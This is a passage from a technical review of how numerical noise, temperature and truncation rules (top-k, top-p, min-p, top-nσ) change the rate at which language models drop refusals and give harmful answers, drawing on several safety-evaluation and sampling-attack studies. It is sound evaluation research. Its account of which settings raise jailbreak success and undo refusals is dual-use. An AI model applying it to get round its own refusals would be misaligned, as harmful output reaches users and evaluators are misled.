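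Their alternative explanation is batching, which works as follows:

1. A server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. With a large batch, each processor core can calculate complete sums for its own share of the work.
3. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and add the partial results.
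4. The split changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. If two tokens nearly tie, this can change which one has the higher logit.

On this account, the server would give the same answers if it received identical batches. But a user can't control what other people send, so from the user's side the answers vary unpredictably.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers replaced the software's calculation routines with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions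 were identical.

Hardware can also affect the results of greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues tested it in 12 configurations, using two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the standard deviation of accuracy on a set of competition math problems across configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format.

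The paper also gives an example of two runs diverging. In one configuration, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a logit gap of about 0.125. In another, "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit gap changed by about 0.125 between the two, which is a single rounding step in BF16 for logits between 16 and 32.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied when they ran test questions 50 times alongside other questions in the same batch. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but after the softmax, the same logit change has much less effect on a probability close to 0 or 1. For example, a shift of 0.125 in the gap between two tokens'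 logits moves a probability from 50% to 53.1%, but from 0.01% only to 0.0113%.

Numerical noise therefore differs from a small positive temperature. Fu and colleagues point out that noise can reverse the order of two close tokens, which temperature never does. Any positive temperature gives every token some chance, however far behind it is, whereas noise under greedy decoding can only promote a token whose gap is smaller than the noise. Shifts of 0.125 logits could overturn a refusal that leads by 0.05, but not one that leads by 9.21.

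These experiments did not measure harmful answers, but the same mechanism could turn a refusal into a harmful answer when the top two tokens are almost equally likely. If the only harmful answers had been the eight of 1,000 Feynman answers that took the less common branch, a single greedy test would have missed them 99.2% of the time. Repeating a test at T = 0 can therefore reveal a harmful answer that the first run missed. But the formula 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ assumes independent draws, and answers that a server computes under similar loads may not be independent.

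### Making greedy decoding repeatable

Fixing the batch size removes only part of the variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time, so other users' requests can't affect the result. Servers often store calculations from the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. This changes how many tokens the model processes together, which can change the rounding. For hosted services, *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) also lists changes in the model version and in how the service routes requests as causes of variation. A fixed random seed, which makes the random draws repeatable, usually can't remove these differences.

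Repeatable calculations are also slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers, while the faster of two repeatable versions took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, another program for running models. According to *Same Request, Different Answer*, SGLang's developers ran their speed tests with the reuse of stored calculations turned off, so the figure doesn't show how much repeatability slows SGLang when reuse is on.

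The slowdown can also affect other users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed repeatable output forced the whole batch to use the slower routines, which cut tokens per second by 56%. The paper suggests such slowdowns may be why developers mostly use repeatable decoding for debugging and verification rather than for serving the public.

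## How top-k, top-p and min-p can make a rate exactly zero

Temperature alone can make a harmful completion extremely unlikely but never impossible. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that the softmax necessarily gives even unrealistic tokens some probability. Truncation rules set the probability of some tokens to exactly zero, so they can do the same to whole completions, and sometimes to the whole harmful set.

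### Four truncation rules

Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens at each step. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used it with k = 10 in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* to write stories from short prompts. Sampling from the full vocabulary could introduce very unlikely words, which damaged the rest of the story because the model had not seen such mistakes in training.

Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because the number of sensible next words varies from one or two to dozens, so no single k suits every step.

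Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. With a fraction of 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 9% when the top token has 90%, but only 2% when the top token has 20%.

Top-nσ keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest logit, with the standard deviation calculated over the whole vocabulary. In *Top-nσ*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that n = 1 worked well.

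The three-token example from the beginning shows how the rules differ. "Sorry", "Well" and "Sure" have probabilities of 76.2%, 19.0% and 4.8% at T = 1, and 57.1%, 28.6% and 14.3% at T = 2. The table is for software that applies temperature before truncating.

| Rule | Kept at T = 1 | Kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | Sorry, Well | Sorry, Well |
| Top-p 0.9 | Sorry, Well | Sorry, Well, Sure |
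| Min-p 0.1 | Sorry, Well | Sorry, Well, Sure |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | Sorry | Sorry |

### One missing token is enough

A completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If any token is outside the kept set at its step, its probability is zero, and so is the completion's. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) classifies top-p as an "incomplete" decoding rule because it gives some tokens zero probability. The stop token can be cut too, and the text can't end at a step where that happens.

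A tester can check whether a known text has zero probability by scoring it with teacher forcing and looking for a position where the text's next token is outside the kept set.

The greedy completion always passes this check, because every rule keeps the top token. So if a model's greedy answer to a prompt is harmful, none of these rules can bring the harmful rate for that prompt to zero.

### When a token enters the kept set

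Suppose again that the software applies temperature before truncation. Top-k keeps the k highest-ranked tokens, and temperature never changes the ranking, so the kept set is the same at every T.

Tang and colleagues prove the same for top-nσ. Dividing every logit by T divides the highest logit and the standard deviation σ by T as well, so the condition for keeping token i is

zᵢ/T ≥ z_max/T − nσ/T

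and T cancels. The rule keeps a token if its logit gap is at most nσ, whatever the temperature. In one calculation they use σ = 1.9 as a typical value. With n = 1, that keeps openings with a gap of up to 1.9 and cuts everything further behind.

Min-p does depend on temperature. A token with gap d has exp(−d/T) times the probability of the top token, so min-p with threshold m keeps it when exp(−d/T) is at least m. Taking logs gives the entry temperature:

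T ≥ d / ln(1/m)

With m = 0.1, min-p keeps tokens whose logits are within 2.3 of the top token's at T = 1 and within 4.6 at T = 2. For any m below 1, min-p keeps every token if the temperature is high enough.

Top-p adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches p, so it keeps a token only if the tokens ranked above it total less than p. By the majorisation result, that total can only fall as temperature rises, so a token kept at one temperature is also kept at all higher temperatures. Some tokens are cut at every temperature. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the total above the token ranked i falls towards (i − 1)/32,000 as temperature rises, so top-p 0.95 always cuts the lowest-ranked 1,600.

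When only two tokens compete, the top-p condition simplifies to T > d / ln(p/(1 − p)). For the compliant opening, which has a gap of 9.21, the entry temperature is about 3.13 with top-p 0.95 and 4.0 with min-p 0.1. The table shows the opening's probability on either side of these temperatures.

| T | No truncation | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0 | 0 |
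| 3.2 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0 |
| 3.9 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0 |
| 4.1 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

At T = 1 this opening is 10,000 times less likely than the refusal, but it is still the second most likely token, so top-k with k of 2 or more never cuts it. Top-nσ with n = 1 and σ = 1.9 cuts it at every temperature.

Other tokens can change the entry temperature under top-p but not under min-p. Suppose the vocabulary also has the 31,998 tail tokens from the earlier example, each 30 logits below the refusal. As temperature rises, their combined probability grows, and the refusal token's share falls below 95% at T = 2.20 instead of 3.13. The compliant opening then enters top-p's kept set with a probability of 1.5%, and the tail tokens begin to enter at about T = 2.26. Under min-p 0.1, the compliant opening still enters at T = 4.0, because min-p depends only on its gap to the top token. The tail tokens stay out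 until T = 13.

Nguyen and colleagues gave a model a sentence about rainbows that should end in "light". At T = 1, the probability of "light" was 98.3% and that of "sunlight" was 1.3%, a logit gap of 4.33. By the formula, min-p 0.1 admits "sunlight" once T reaches 1.88. In their comparison at T = 3, min-p kept only those two tokens, while top-p also kept "water", "sunshine", "a" and "moisture".

When top-p or min-p is applied after temperature, sampling becomes exactly greedy at a low enough positive temperature, whereas untruncated sampling only approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero. This happens once the runner-up token is outside the kept set at every step of the greedy completion. If the smallest gap between the top two logits along that completion is 2, min-p 0.1 produces only that completion at any temperature below 0.87. A tester who draws 10,000 samples at T = 0.7 would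 then get 10,000 copies of the same answer, apart from any numerical noise.

### Jumps in the harmful rate

The harmful rate is a smooth function of temperature without truncation, but it can jump when top-p or min-p is applied after temperature. If all answers that start with the compliant opening are harmful and no others are, the harmful rate under min-p 0.1 is exactly zero up to T = 4.0 and then jumps to 9.1%. Under top-p 0.95, it jumps from zero to 5% at about T = 3.13.

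The jumps have a maximum size. Under min-p, a token that has just entered has m times the probability of the top token, so its share is at most m/(1 + m), or 9.1% for m = 0.1. Under top-p, its share is at most 1 − p. Both limits apply to one token entering at one step. The effect on the harmful rate is smaller if the model rarely reaches that step, and larger if several tokens enter at the same temperature.

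The rate can also jump down. When a harmless token enters the kept set, it takes probability from the tokens already there, including those that lead to harmful answers.

Between entry temperatures, the kept sets are constant, so the earlier smoothness proof applies. With a length limit, the number of jumps is finite because there are finitely many possible texts and finitely many tokens that could follow each one. The number can still be extremely large for a long answer, but most of the jumps are far too small to measure. A jump is visible only if a token enters with a substantial share of the probability at a step the model often reaches, such as the first.

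### Kept sets in real models

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded how many tokens each rule keeps. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was partway through a science-fiction story, and its most likely next token had a probability of 45%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens that top-p 0.9 kept from 4 to 51,845, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000. Min-p 0.1 kept 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 8 at temperature 2, so only four tokens had logits between 2.3 and 4.6 below the top token's. Top-nσ kept the same three tokens at both temperatures.

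They also recorded sizes over the first 2,048 tokens of long stories by ten models:

| Rule | Median kept at T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Steps with one kept token at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 50 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | 41,508 | 89,581 | 46% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 59% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52% |

When only one token is kept at a step, that token is always sampled, and small changes in temperature have no effect. Under min-p 0.1 at T = 1, more than half the steps kept only one token. At T = 2, however, min-p sometimes kept thousands of tokens, far more than the median.

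The growth also depends on the model. At T = 1.5, top-p still kept a median of one token for Gemma-4-31B, but between 28,000 and 143,000 for three other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that Gemma's distribution stays peaked because the model limits the size of its final logits, but they did not test this separately.

Researchers have proposed other rules whose kept sets should not grow as temperature rises. After the words "The capital of France is", the rule in *Min-k Sampling* (2026) selects "Paris" at both T = 1 and T = 5. La Rosa puts a rule called P-less in the same category, but its cutoff depends on temperature if the software applies temperature first. P-less keeps each token whose probability is at least the chance that two independent draws would give the same token. Roush and colleagues found that the median kept set under P-less grew from 1 token at T = 1 to 21 at T = 2.

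### Truncating before or after temperature

Software can also truncate first, using the T = 1 probabilities, and then apply temperature only to the remaining tokens. According to Roush and colleagues, Hugging Face's Transformers library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, truncates first. La Rosa also reports that llama.cpp truncates first by default. The order makes no difference to top-k or top-nσ.

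If truncation comes before temperature scaling, the rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature, so the harmful rate is again a smooth function of temperature. A token that the rule cuts at T = 1 has zero probability at all temperatures, so no temperature setting can bring back the opening with a gap of 9.21 under min-p 0.1 or top-p 0.95.

When T is below 1, truncating before applying temperature is more permissive than truncating after. A temperature below 1 makes unlikely tokens even less likely, so a truncation rule applied afterwards cuts more of them than it would at T = 1.

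To compare the two orders, suppose a compliant opening is 2 logits behind the refusal. The answer is harmful if the next 100 tokens are all coherent, and the tail is the same as before (50,000 tokens with a gap of 20). The harmful rates are:

| T | No truncation | Min-p 0.1 after temperature | Top-p 0.95 after temperature | Either rule before temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0 | 0 | 1.8% |
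| 0.7 | 5.4% | 0 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 1.5 | under 0.01% | 20.9% | 1.5% | 20.9% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 33.9% | under 0.01% | 33.9% |

At T = 0.7 with min-p 0.1, the harmful rate is zero if the software applies temperature first and 5.4% if it truncates first. Two testers could therefore get different harmful rates with the same model, prompt, temperature and min-p value if their programs apply these steps in different orders.

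When La Rosa reversed the order for top-p and min-p, accuracy on math and multiple-choice questions changed by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. This is reassuring for ordinary tasks but less so for rare harmful answers, because many of the harmful rates testers want to measure are far below 4%.

Default settings can also truncate the output distribution without the user asking. Roush and colleagues describe llama.cpp's default as a chain of top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. A tester who sets only the temperature may therefore be sampling from a truncated distribution.

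### Surviving completions become more likely

The probability that a rule removes from some tokens goes to the others. Let Kₜ be the total probability of the kept set at step t, after applying temperature but before renormalising. If all of a completion's tokens survive, its new probability is

P_truncated(y) = P_token(y) / (K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L)

where P_token(y) is its probability at the same temperature without truncation. If the kept set has 95% of the probability at every step, a 50-token completion becomes 1/0.95⁵⁰, or about 13, times more likely. A 200-token completion becomes about 28,500 times more likely.

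Under top-p 0.95 applied after temperature, Kₜ is never below 0.95, so these figures are the largest possible gains. Min-p and top-k have no such fixed limit. In the rainbow example at T = 3, min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", which together have 42.5% of the probability, so renormalising raises the probability of "sunlight" from 8.1% to 19.1% in a single step. Holtzman and colleagues warn of a similar problem with top-k when k is large and few tokens are suitable, because the kept set then includes unsuitable tokens and renormalising makes them more likely.

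Truncation can raise a harmful rate substantially when most of the probability it removes belonged to incoherent text. In the table above, at T = 1.5 without truncation, the model nearly always draws a tail token somewhere in the 100 steps, and the harmful rate is under 0.01%. Min-p 0.1 cuts every tail token, so the harmful rate equals the probability of the compliant opening, 20.9%, which is about 2,400 times higher. Top-p 0.95 keeps some tail tokens at this temperature, but the rate is still about 170 times higher than without truncation.

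Removing the tail also prevents the harmful rate from collapsing at high temperatures. In the min-p column, the rate keeps rising until T = 8.7, when tail tokens enter the candidate set. If the sampler truncates before applying temperature, the rate rises towards 50% and never collapses.

Experiments on ordinary tasks support this mechanism. Roush and colleagues had four models write long stories, which a language model then scored from 1 to 10. Stories written with min-p 0.1 scored 4.6 at T = 1. At T = 3, they scored 1.1 if temperature was applied before min-p, but still 4.6 if the software chose the kept set at T = 1. Choosing the set at T = 1 helped top-p only partly, raising its score at T = 3 from 1.0 to 2.6, and did not help top-k. Top-p kept an average of 73 tokens per step even at T = 1, so its kept set already included some unsuitable tokens.

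With the right truncation rule, models can also complete long tasks that need exact wording, even at high temperatures. The same researchers gave 100 software bugs to coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands by themselves. At T = 2, agents based on Qwen3.5-9B fixed 51 of the bugs with top-nσ and none with top-p or top-k. In La Rosa's tests, every truncation rule improved the accuracy of the fragile models at T = 1.3, and the best rule for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7.

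These studies measured useful answers. But if truncation keeps a model coherent enough to fix software at T = 2, it may also keep the model coherent enough to finish a long harmful answer, as long as truncation doesn't remove the tokens that begin it. Without truncation, the rate of harmful completions at T = 2 may be low only because the model can no longer write coherently.

### Truncation as a safeguard

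Truncation can remove a real risk. An opening with a gap of 9.21 has a probability of about one in 10,000 at T = 1, so if every answer that begins with it is harmful, a million requests would produce about 100 harmful answers. Min-p 0.1 or top-p 0.95 would eliminate these without extra training or computing time.

The harmful rate is exactly zero only if the rule cuts every harmful completion. In the three-token example, top-p 0.9 cuts "Sure" at T = 1, and "Sure" accounted for more than two thirds of the 6.3% harmful rate. But one in ten answers that open with "Well" is also harmful, so if the probabilities of later tokens stay the same, the harmful rate falls only to 2.1%. A real model can begin a harmful answer in many ways, including with words that could open a refusal or a harmless answer. The rule would have to cut at least one token from every harmful answer.

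Truncation rules cut tokens for being unlikely, whether or not they lead to harm, so they can also cut the start of a refusal. Suppose a jailbroken model opens with compliance 96% of the time and with a refusal the other 4%. At T = 1, top-p 0.95 cuts the refusal because the compliant opening alone has more than 95% of the probability. If every compliant answer is harmful, truncation raises the harmful rate from 96% to 100%.

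*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below some probability can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could occur in the kind of text the model imitates. Such a rule also necessarily discards some tokens that could occur. A harmful answer can be plausible text, so the theorem does not guarantee that the rule will exclude it.

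A zero also applies only to the prompt tested, because rewording the request changes the logits. If another wording reduces the gap of the compliant opening from 9.21 to 2, min-p 0.1 at T = 1 no longer removes that opening, and its probability rises from zero to 11.9%. Such changes are realistic, since the paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested raised one request's harmful rate about 10,000-fold.

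Even with the prompt fixed, numerical noise can make a zero probability positive if the token is close to the threshold. Under min-p 0.1 at T = 1, an opening with a gap of 2.35 is just outside the kept set. If a different batch size narrows the gap by 0.125, the opening enters the set and has a probability of 9.8%. Without truncation, the same shift would only raise its probability from 8.7% to 9.8%.

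Truncation works as a safeguard only while it is switched on. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn it off, which restores every completion it had removed.

### Exact zeros and unobserved answers

Finding no harmful answers in a sample does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a tester who draws 10,000 answers still has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones. A tester who sees none in 10,000 draws can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.03%.

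Truncation makes it more important to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in a million, because the two call for different responses. Over a billion requests, a rate of one in a million would produce about 1,000 harmful answers, while a rate of exactly zero would produce none as long as the prompt, the settings and the model's calculations stay the same.

A published zero may also be rounded. In their study of memorised books, Cooper and colleagues note that a passage with a probability of 0% will never appear, however often someone repeats the prompt. But they count passages with a probability below 0.1% as not extracted, in effect rounding them down to 0%. A passage with a probability of 0.05% would still appear about once in every 2,000 attempts.

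A tester can find out whether a single text has a probability of exactly zero by running the model on it once. To find out the same for the whole set of harmful completions, the tester would have to check every completion that survives truncation. If 41% of the steps in a 100-token answer keep at least two tokens, as in the min-p stories above, at least 2⁴¹ completions survive, or about two trillion. Refusals may be more predictable than stories, but a full check is practical only if nearly every step keeps a single token.

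Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) partly solve the same problem for research on memorisation in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They want the total probability of all texts that differ from a training passage by at most a few tokens. There are far too many such texts to score one by one, and sampling also takes many draws. If the texts have a total probability of 1%, about 300 draws are needed for a 95% chance of producing at least one of them. Reliably estimating a total of 0.1% takes about 100,000 draws.

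Their method searches for the most probable texts that the truncation rule allows, in this case top-k with k = 40:

1. Start with the prompt and extend it by each token in the kept set, using the renormalised probabilities.
2. Retain the 20 most probable partial texts and drop the rest.
3. Extend each of these in the same way, and repeat until the texts reach the required length. At the last step, keep all the results.
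4. Add up the probabilities of the finished texts that are close enough to the target.

The total is a guaranteed lower bound, because the texts are all different and the probability of each is known exactly. Calculating it takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 7B, the lower bound was about 1%, which is 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. Drawing 20 samples produced no hits.

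The results also show that a zero for one wording can be misleading. In some cases, the exact passage had a reported probability of 0, while passages close to it had a total probability of over 85%. For another *Gatsby* passage, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact text, and including two near-copies raised the total to 35.8%. Truncating away one wording of a harmful answer could likewise leave most of the harmful rate in place.

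A similar search could put limits on a harmful rate if it used a judge instead of comparing completions with a target text. The harmful completions it found would give a lower bound, and a single one would prove that the rate is not zero. However, the original search relies on memorised texts being highly probable. A harmful answer with an unlikely opening could be dropped at an early step, so finding no harmful completions would not prove that the rate is zero.

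The harmless completions that the search finds also give an upper bound on the harmful rate. If their probabilities add up to 99.9%, the harmful rate is at most 0.1%. To prove that the rate is exactly zero, the tester would have to find every surviving completion and show that none is harmful.

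## What experiments that vary temperature have found

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, credit a 2023 study by Huang, Gupta and colleagues with showing that changing decoding settings such as temperature could substantially raise the rate of harmful answers from open-weight models. In later experiments, raising the temperature has increased the rate, decreased it or barely changed it. These results differ partly because the experiments use different prompts, truncation rules and definitions of failure.

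### A small rise in one model

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found that safety failures rose steadily with temperature in Gemma-3N-E4B, a small open-weight model. The study sampled 100 answers per prompt at each temperature, using prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark that groups risky requests by category. About 5.5% of answers were failures at T = 0, 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1.

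These failures include more than harmful answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reported the same figures two months earlier, in February, and described the scoring. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, labels each answer as safe and coherent, harmful, non-refusal, gibberish, or a mixture of gibberish and harm. Every label except the first counts as a failure. "Non-refusal" covers even a safe, academic answer to a harmful request if the answer never explicitly refuses.

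The rise could come from compliant openings becoming more likely as temperature increases. It could also come partly from more gibberish. Neither paper splits the three rates by label or gives rates for individual prompts, so the experiment doesn't test either explanation.

On average, the share of answers that fail is the same for one sample as for 100, but the chance of seeing at least one failure grows with the number of samples. The April paper also claims that the estimated failure probability starts near zero and grows as more samples are taken. The February paper describes the same data more accurately, saying that the average is already above zero with one sample, then shifts and stabilises.

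### Three flat curves and one fall

In February, Broadwater also compared four models on 90 other AIR-BENCH prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-3N-E4B changed little relative to their uncertainty. The rate for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8.

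That looks like a model becoming safer as temperature rises, but the labels at T = 0 suggest otherwise:

| Label at T = 0 | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma-3N-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, including mixed with gibberish | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Non-refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Gibberish only | 6.1% | 0% |
| All failures | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Harmful answers and non-refusals together made up only 1.7 points of GPT-OSS's failure rate at T = 0. Even if both had disappeared at T = 0.8, that would not explain a fall of nearly 5 points, so at least 3 points must come from fewer gibberish labels. The rate of harmful answers may have risen or fallen, because a total failure rate of 3% at T = 0.8 is compatible with no harmful answers or with more than twice as many as at T = 0.

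The judge's instructions count repetitive nonsense and cut-off sentences as gibberish. If greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, a gibberish rate of 6.1% would correspond to five or six of the 90 prompts. Low temperatures can make models repeat themselves, as Pythia 160M did at T = 0.4 in the experiment by Nakaishi and colleagues. A little randomness might prevent this repetition, but this is a guess because Broadwater doesn't give the labels at T = 0.5 or 0.8.

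The flat curves have at least two possible explanations. At T = 0.8, a compliant opening that is 5 logits behind a refusal has a probability of only about 0.2%, so firmly refused prompts would add little to the average. Increases on some prompts could also cancel decreases on others. The published averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The April paper covers the same four-model comparison and says that failure rates rise with temperature, but it gives no numbers to support this claim. The plot in the February paper contradicts the claim.

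Gemma-3N-E4B's failure rate depended more on the choice of prompts than on temperature. At T = 0, it was about 5.5% on one set of AIR-BENCH prompts and 19.5% on the other. Raising the temperature from T = 0 to T = 1 added 2.1 percentage points on the first set.

### Refusals lost at high temperatures

Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures and separated incoherent text from other failures. They gave seven open-weight models 1,300 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 1,350 prompts that it should answer, drawn from three benchmarks. For each prompt, each model gave one greedy answer, plus ten sampled answers at each of T = 1, 1.5 and 2. Answers were limited to 128 tokens. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and a separate detector checked for degenerate text.

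Their main measure is the percentage of sampled answers that are still coherent refusals, for prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. At T = 2 it averaged 91.9% and ranged from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and benchmarks. They also counted the refused prompts for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent non-refusal. The table shows this second measure, followed by the share of the 1,300 harmful requests that each model refused, calculated from their results for the three benchmarks.

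| Model | Non-refusal in ten samples, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Harmful requests refused, greedy | Harmful requests refused, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 86.7% | 80.8% |
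| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 78.5% | 76.0% |

The ten-sample figure rises with temperature for every model. But a non-refusal isn't always harmful, partly because models also refuse some harmless requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,107 prompts under greedy decoding, and 88 of those were requests it should have answered, so a sampled answer to any of the 88 is an improvement.

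The ten-sample figures also suggest that the risk is concentrated on certain prompts. On harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of its samples at T = 2 were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had that rate, about 47% would produce at least one non-refusal in ten samples. The observed figure was 25.1%, though that group also included the 88 harmless requests.

Changes in how answers begin could explain why models stop refusing. Howard and colleagues examined this in Qwen2.5-7B, using 91 harmful requests for which its greedy answer opened with a refusal. In 87 cases, that answer began with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of samples departed from the greedy answer within the first four tokens, but most of the model's answers were still refusals, often worded differently. A particular refusal can therefore become much less likely while the total probability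 of refusing hardly changes.

This is good evidence that temperature changes the opening, but it doesn't show that the opening causes the lost refusals. A direct test would fix the first few tokens of the refusal, sample the rest at T = 2 and check whether the model still refuses. Instead, Howard and colleagues built a safeguard that begins each answer with greedy decoding. If that answer looks like a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the model starts again at the high temperature. The safeguard raised the average share of refusals preserved at T = 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%.

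Truncation made the experiment possible at such high temperatures. With its default setting, top-p 0.9 alone, Llama-3.1-8B produced degenerate text in 70.5% of answers at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2, so Howard and colleagues switched it to P-less, a truncation rule discussed earlier, which kept its text coherent. The other six models used their recommended combinations of top-p and top-k.

The results support the earlier prediction that a model can still fail to refuse at high temperatures even when truncation keeps its output coherent. Llama's non-refusal figure rises faster between T = 1.5 and T = 2 than between T = 1 and T = 1.5. This could happen because truncation stops excluding some tokens that begin a compliant answer, or because such tokens were already kept and became more probable. Howard and colleagues did not record which tokens survived truncation, so their results can't separate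 these explanations.

When the greedy answer to a prompt was neither a refusal nor harmful, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the samples at T = 2 were harmful, depending on the model. This is reassuring about ordinary requests but less informative about dangerous ones. Of the 1,543 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B did not refuse under greedy decoding, 1,262 were requests it should have answered.

### Refusals gained at the same time

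Measures that include only prompts the model refuses under greedy decoding, or only prompts it answers harmlessly, can't show whether a higher temperature makes responses safer. On those prompts, raising the temperature can only reduce refusals or add harmful answers. Responses might improve on prompts where the greedy answer complied with a harmful request, but both measures exclude them.

Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful requests under greedy decoding. At T = 2, an average of about 76 of these no longer received a coherent refusal, but about 41 of the other 281 now did. The total number of refusals therefore fell by only about 35, or 2.7 percentage points. Relative to the size of each group, the shift towards refusal was larger. About 15% of the samples for the 281 requests were refusals, whereas about 7.5% of the samples for the 1,019 were no longer coherent refusals.

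Near-ties between possible openings of a response would produce this pattern, because a higher temperature moves probability away from whichever opening narrowly leads. Howard and colleagues didn't measure logit gaps, so their data are consistent with this explanation but don't show whether it is correct.

Raising the temperature can add more refusals than it removes. On the harmful requests in one benchmark, XSTest, Gemma-4-E2B refused 83.5% under greedy decoding and 85.1% at T = 2. Across the whole benchmark, it still refused only 94.5% of the requests it had refused under greedy decoding. The 94.5% figure alone would suggest weaker safety, although the refusal rate on harmful requests suggests a slight improvement.

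### When the best temperature depends on the number of samples

In a smaller experiment in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent four models unaltered harmful requests, the first 100 prompts from HarmBench. They drew up to 1,000 answers per prompt, with no top-p or top-k truncation. A judge model trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a prompt counted as a success if any answer scored above 0.5.

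| Model | Samples per prompt | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 10 | – | 19% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 100 | – | 32% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,000 | – | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 16% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | – | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | – | 44% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | – | 61% | 71% |

The T = 0 results cover only one sample, since further greedy answers would be the same apart from numerical noise. Greedy decoding has the highest success rate for both models with one sample, but T = 1 has the highest with 1,000. For Gemma, T = 0.7 is ahead at ten samples and behind at 100. Each prompt accounts for one percentage point, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

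Beyer and colleagues conclude that higher temperatures lead to more harmful results, but their table supports this only when many samples are drawn. With one sample, the table shows no clear effect, including for the two models with extra safety defences, whose success rates are at most 1% at every temperature.

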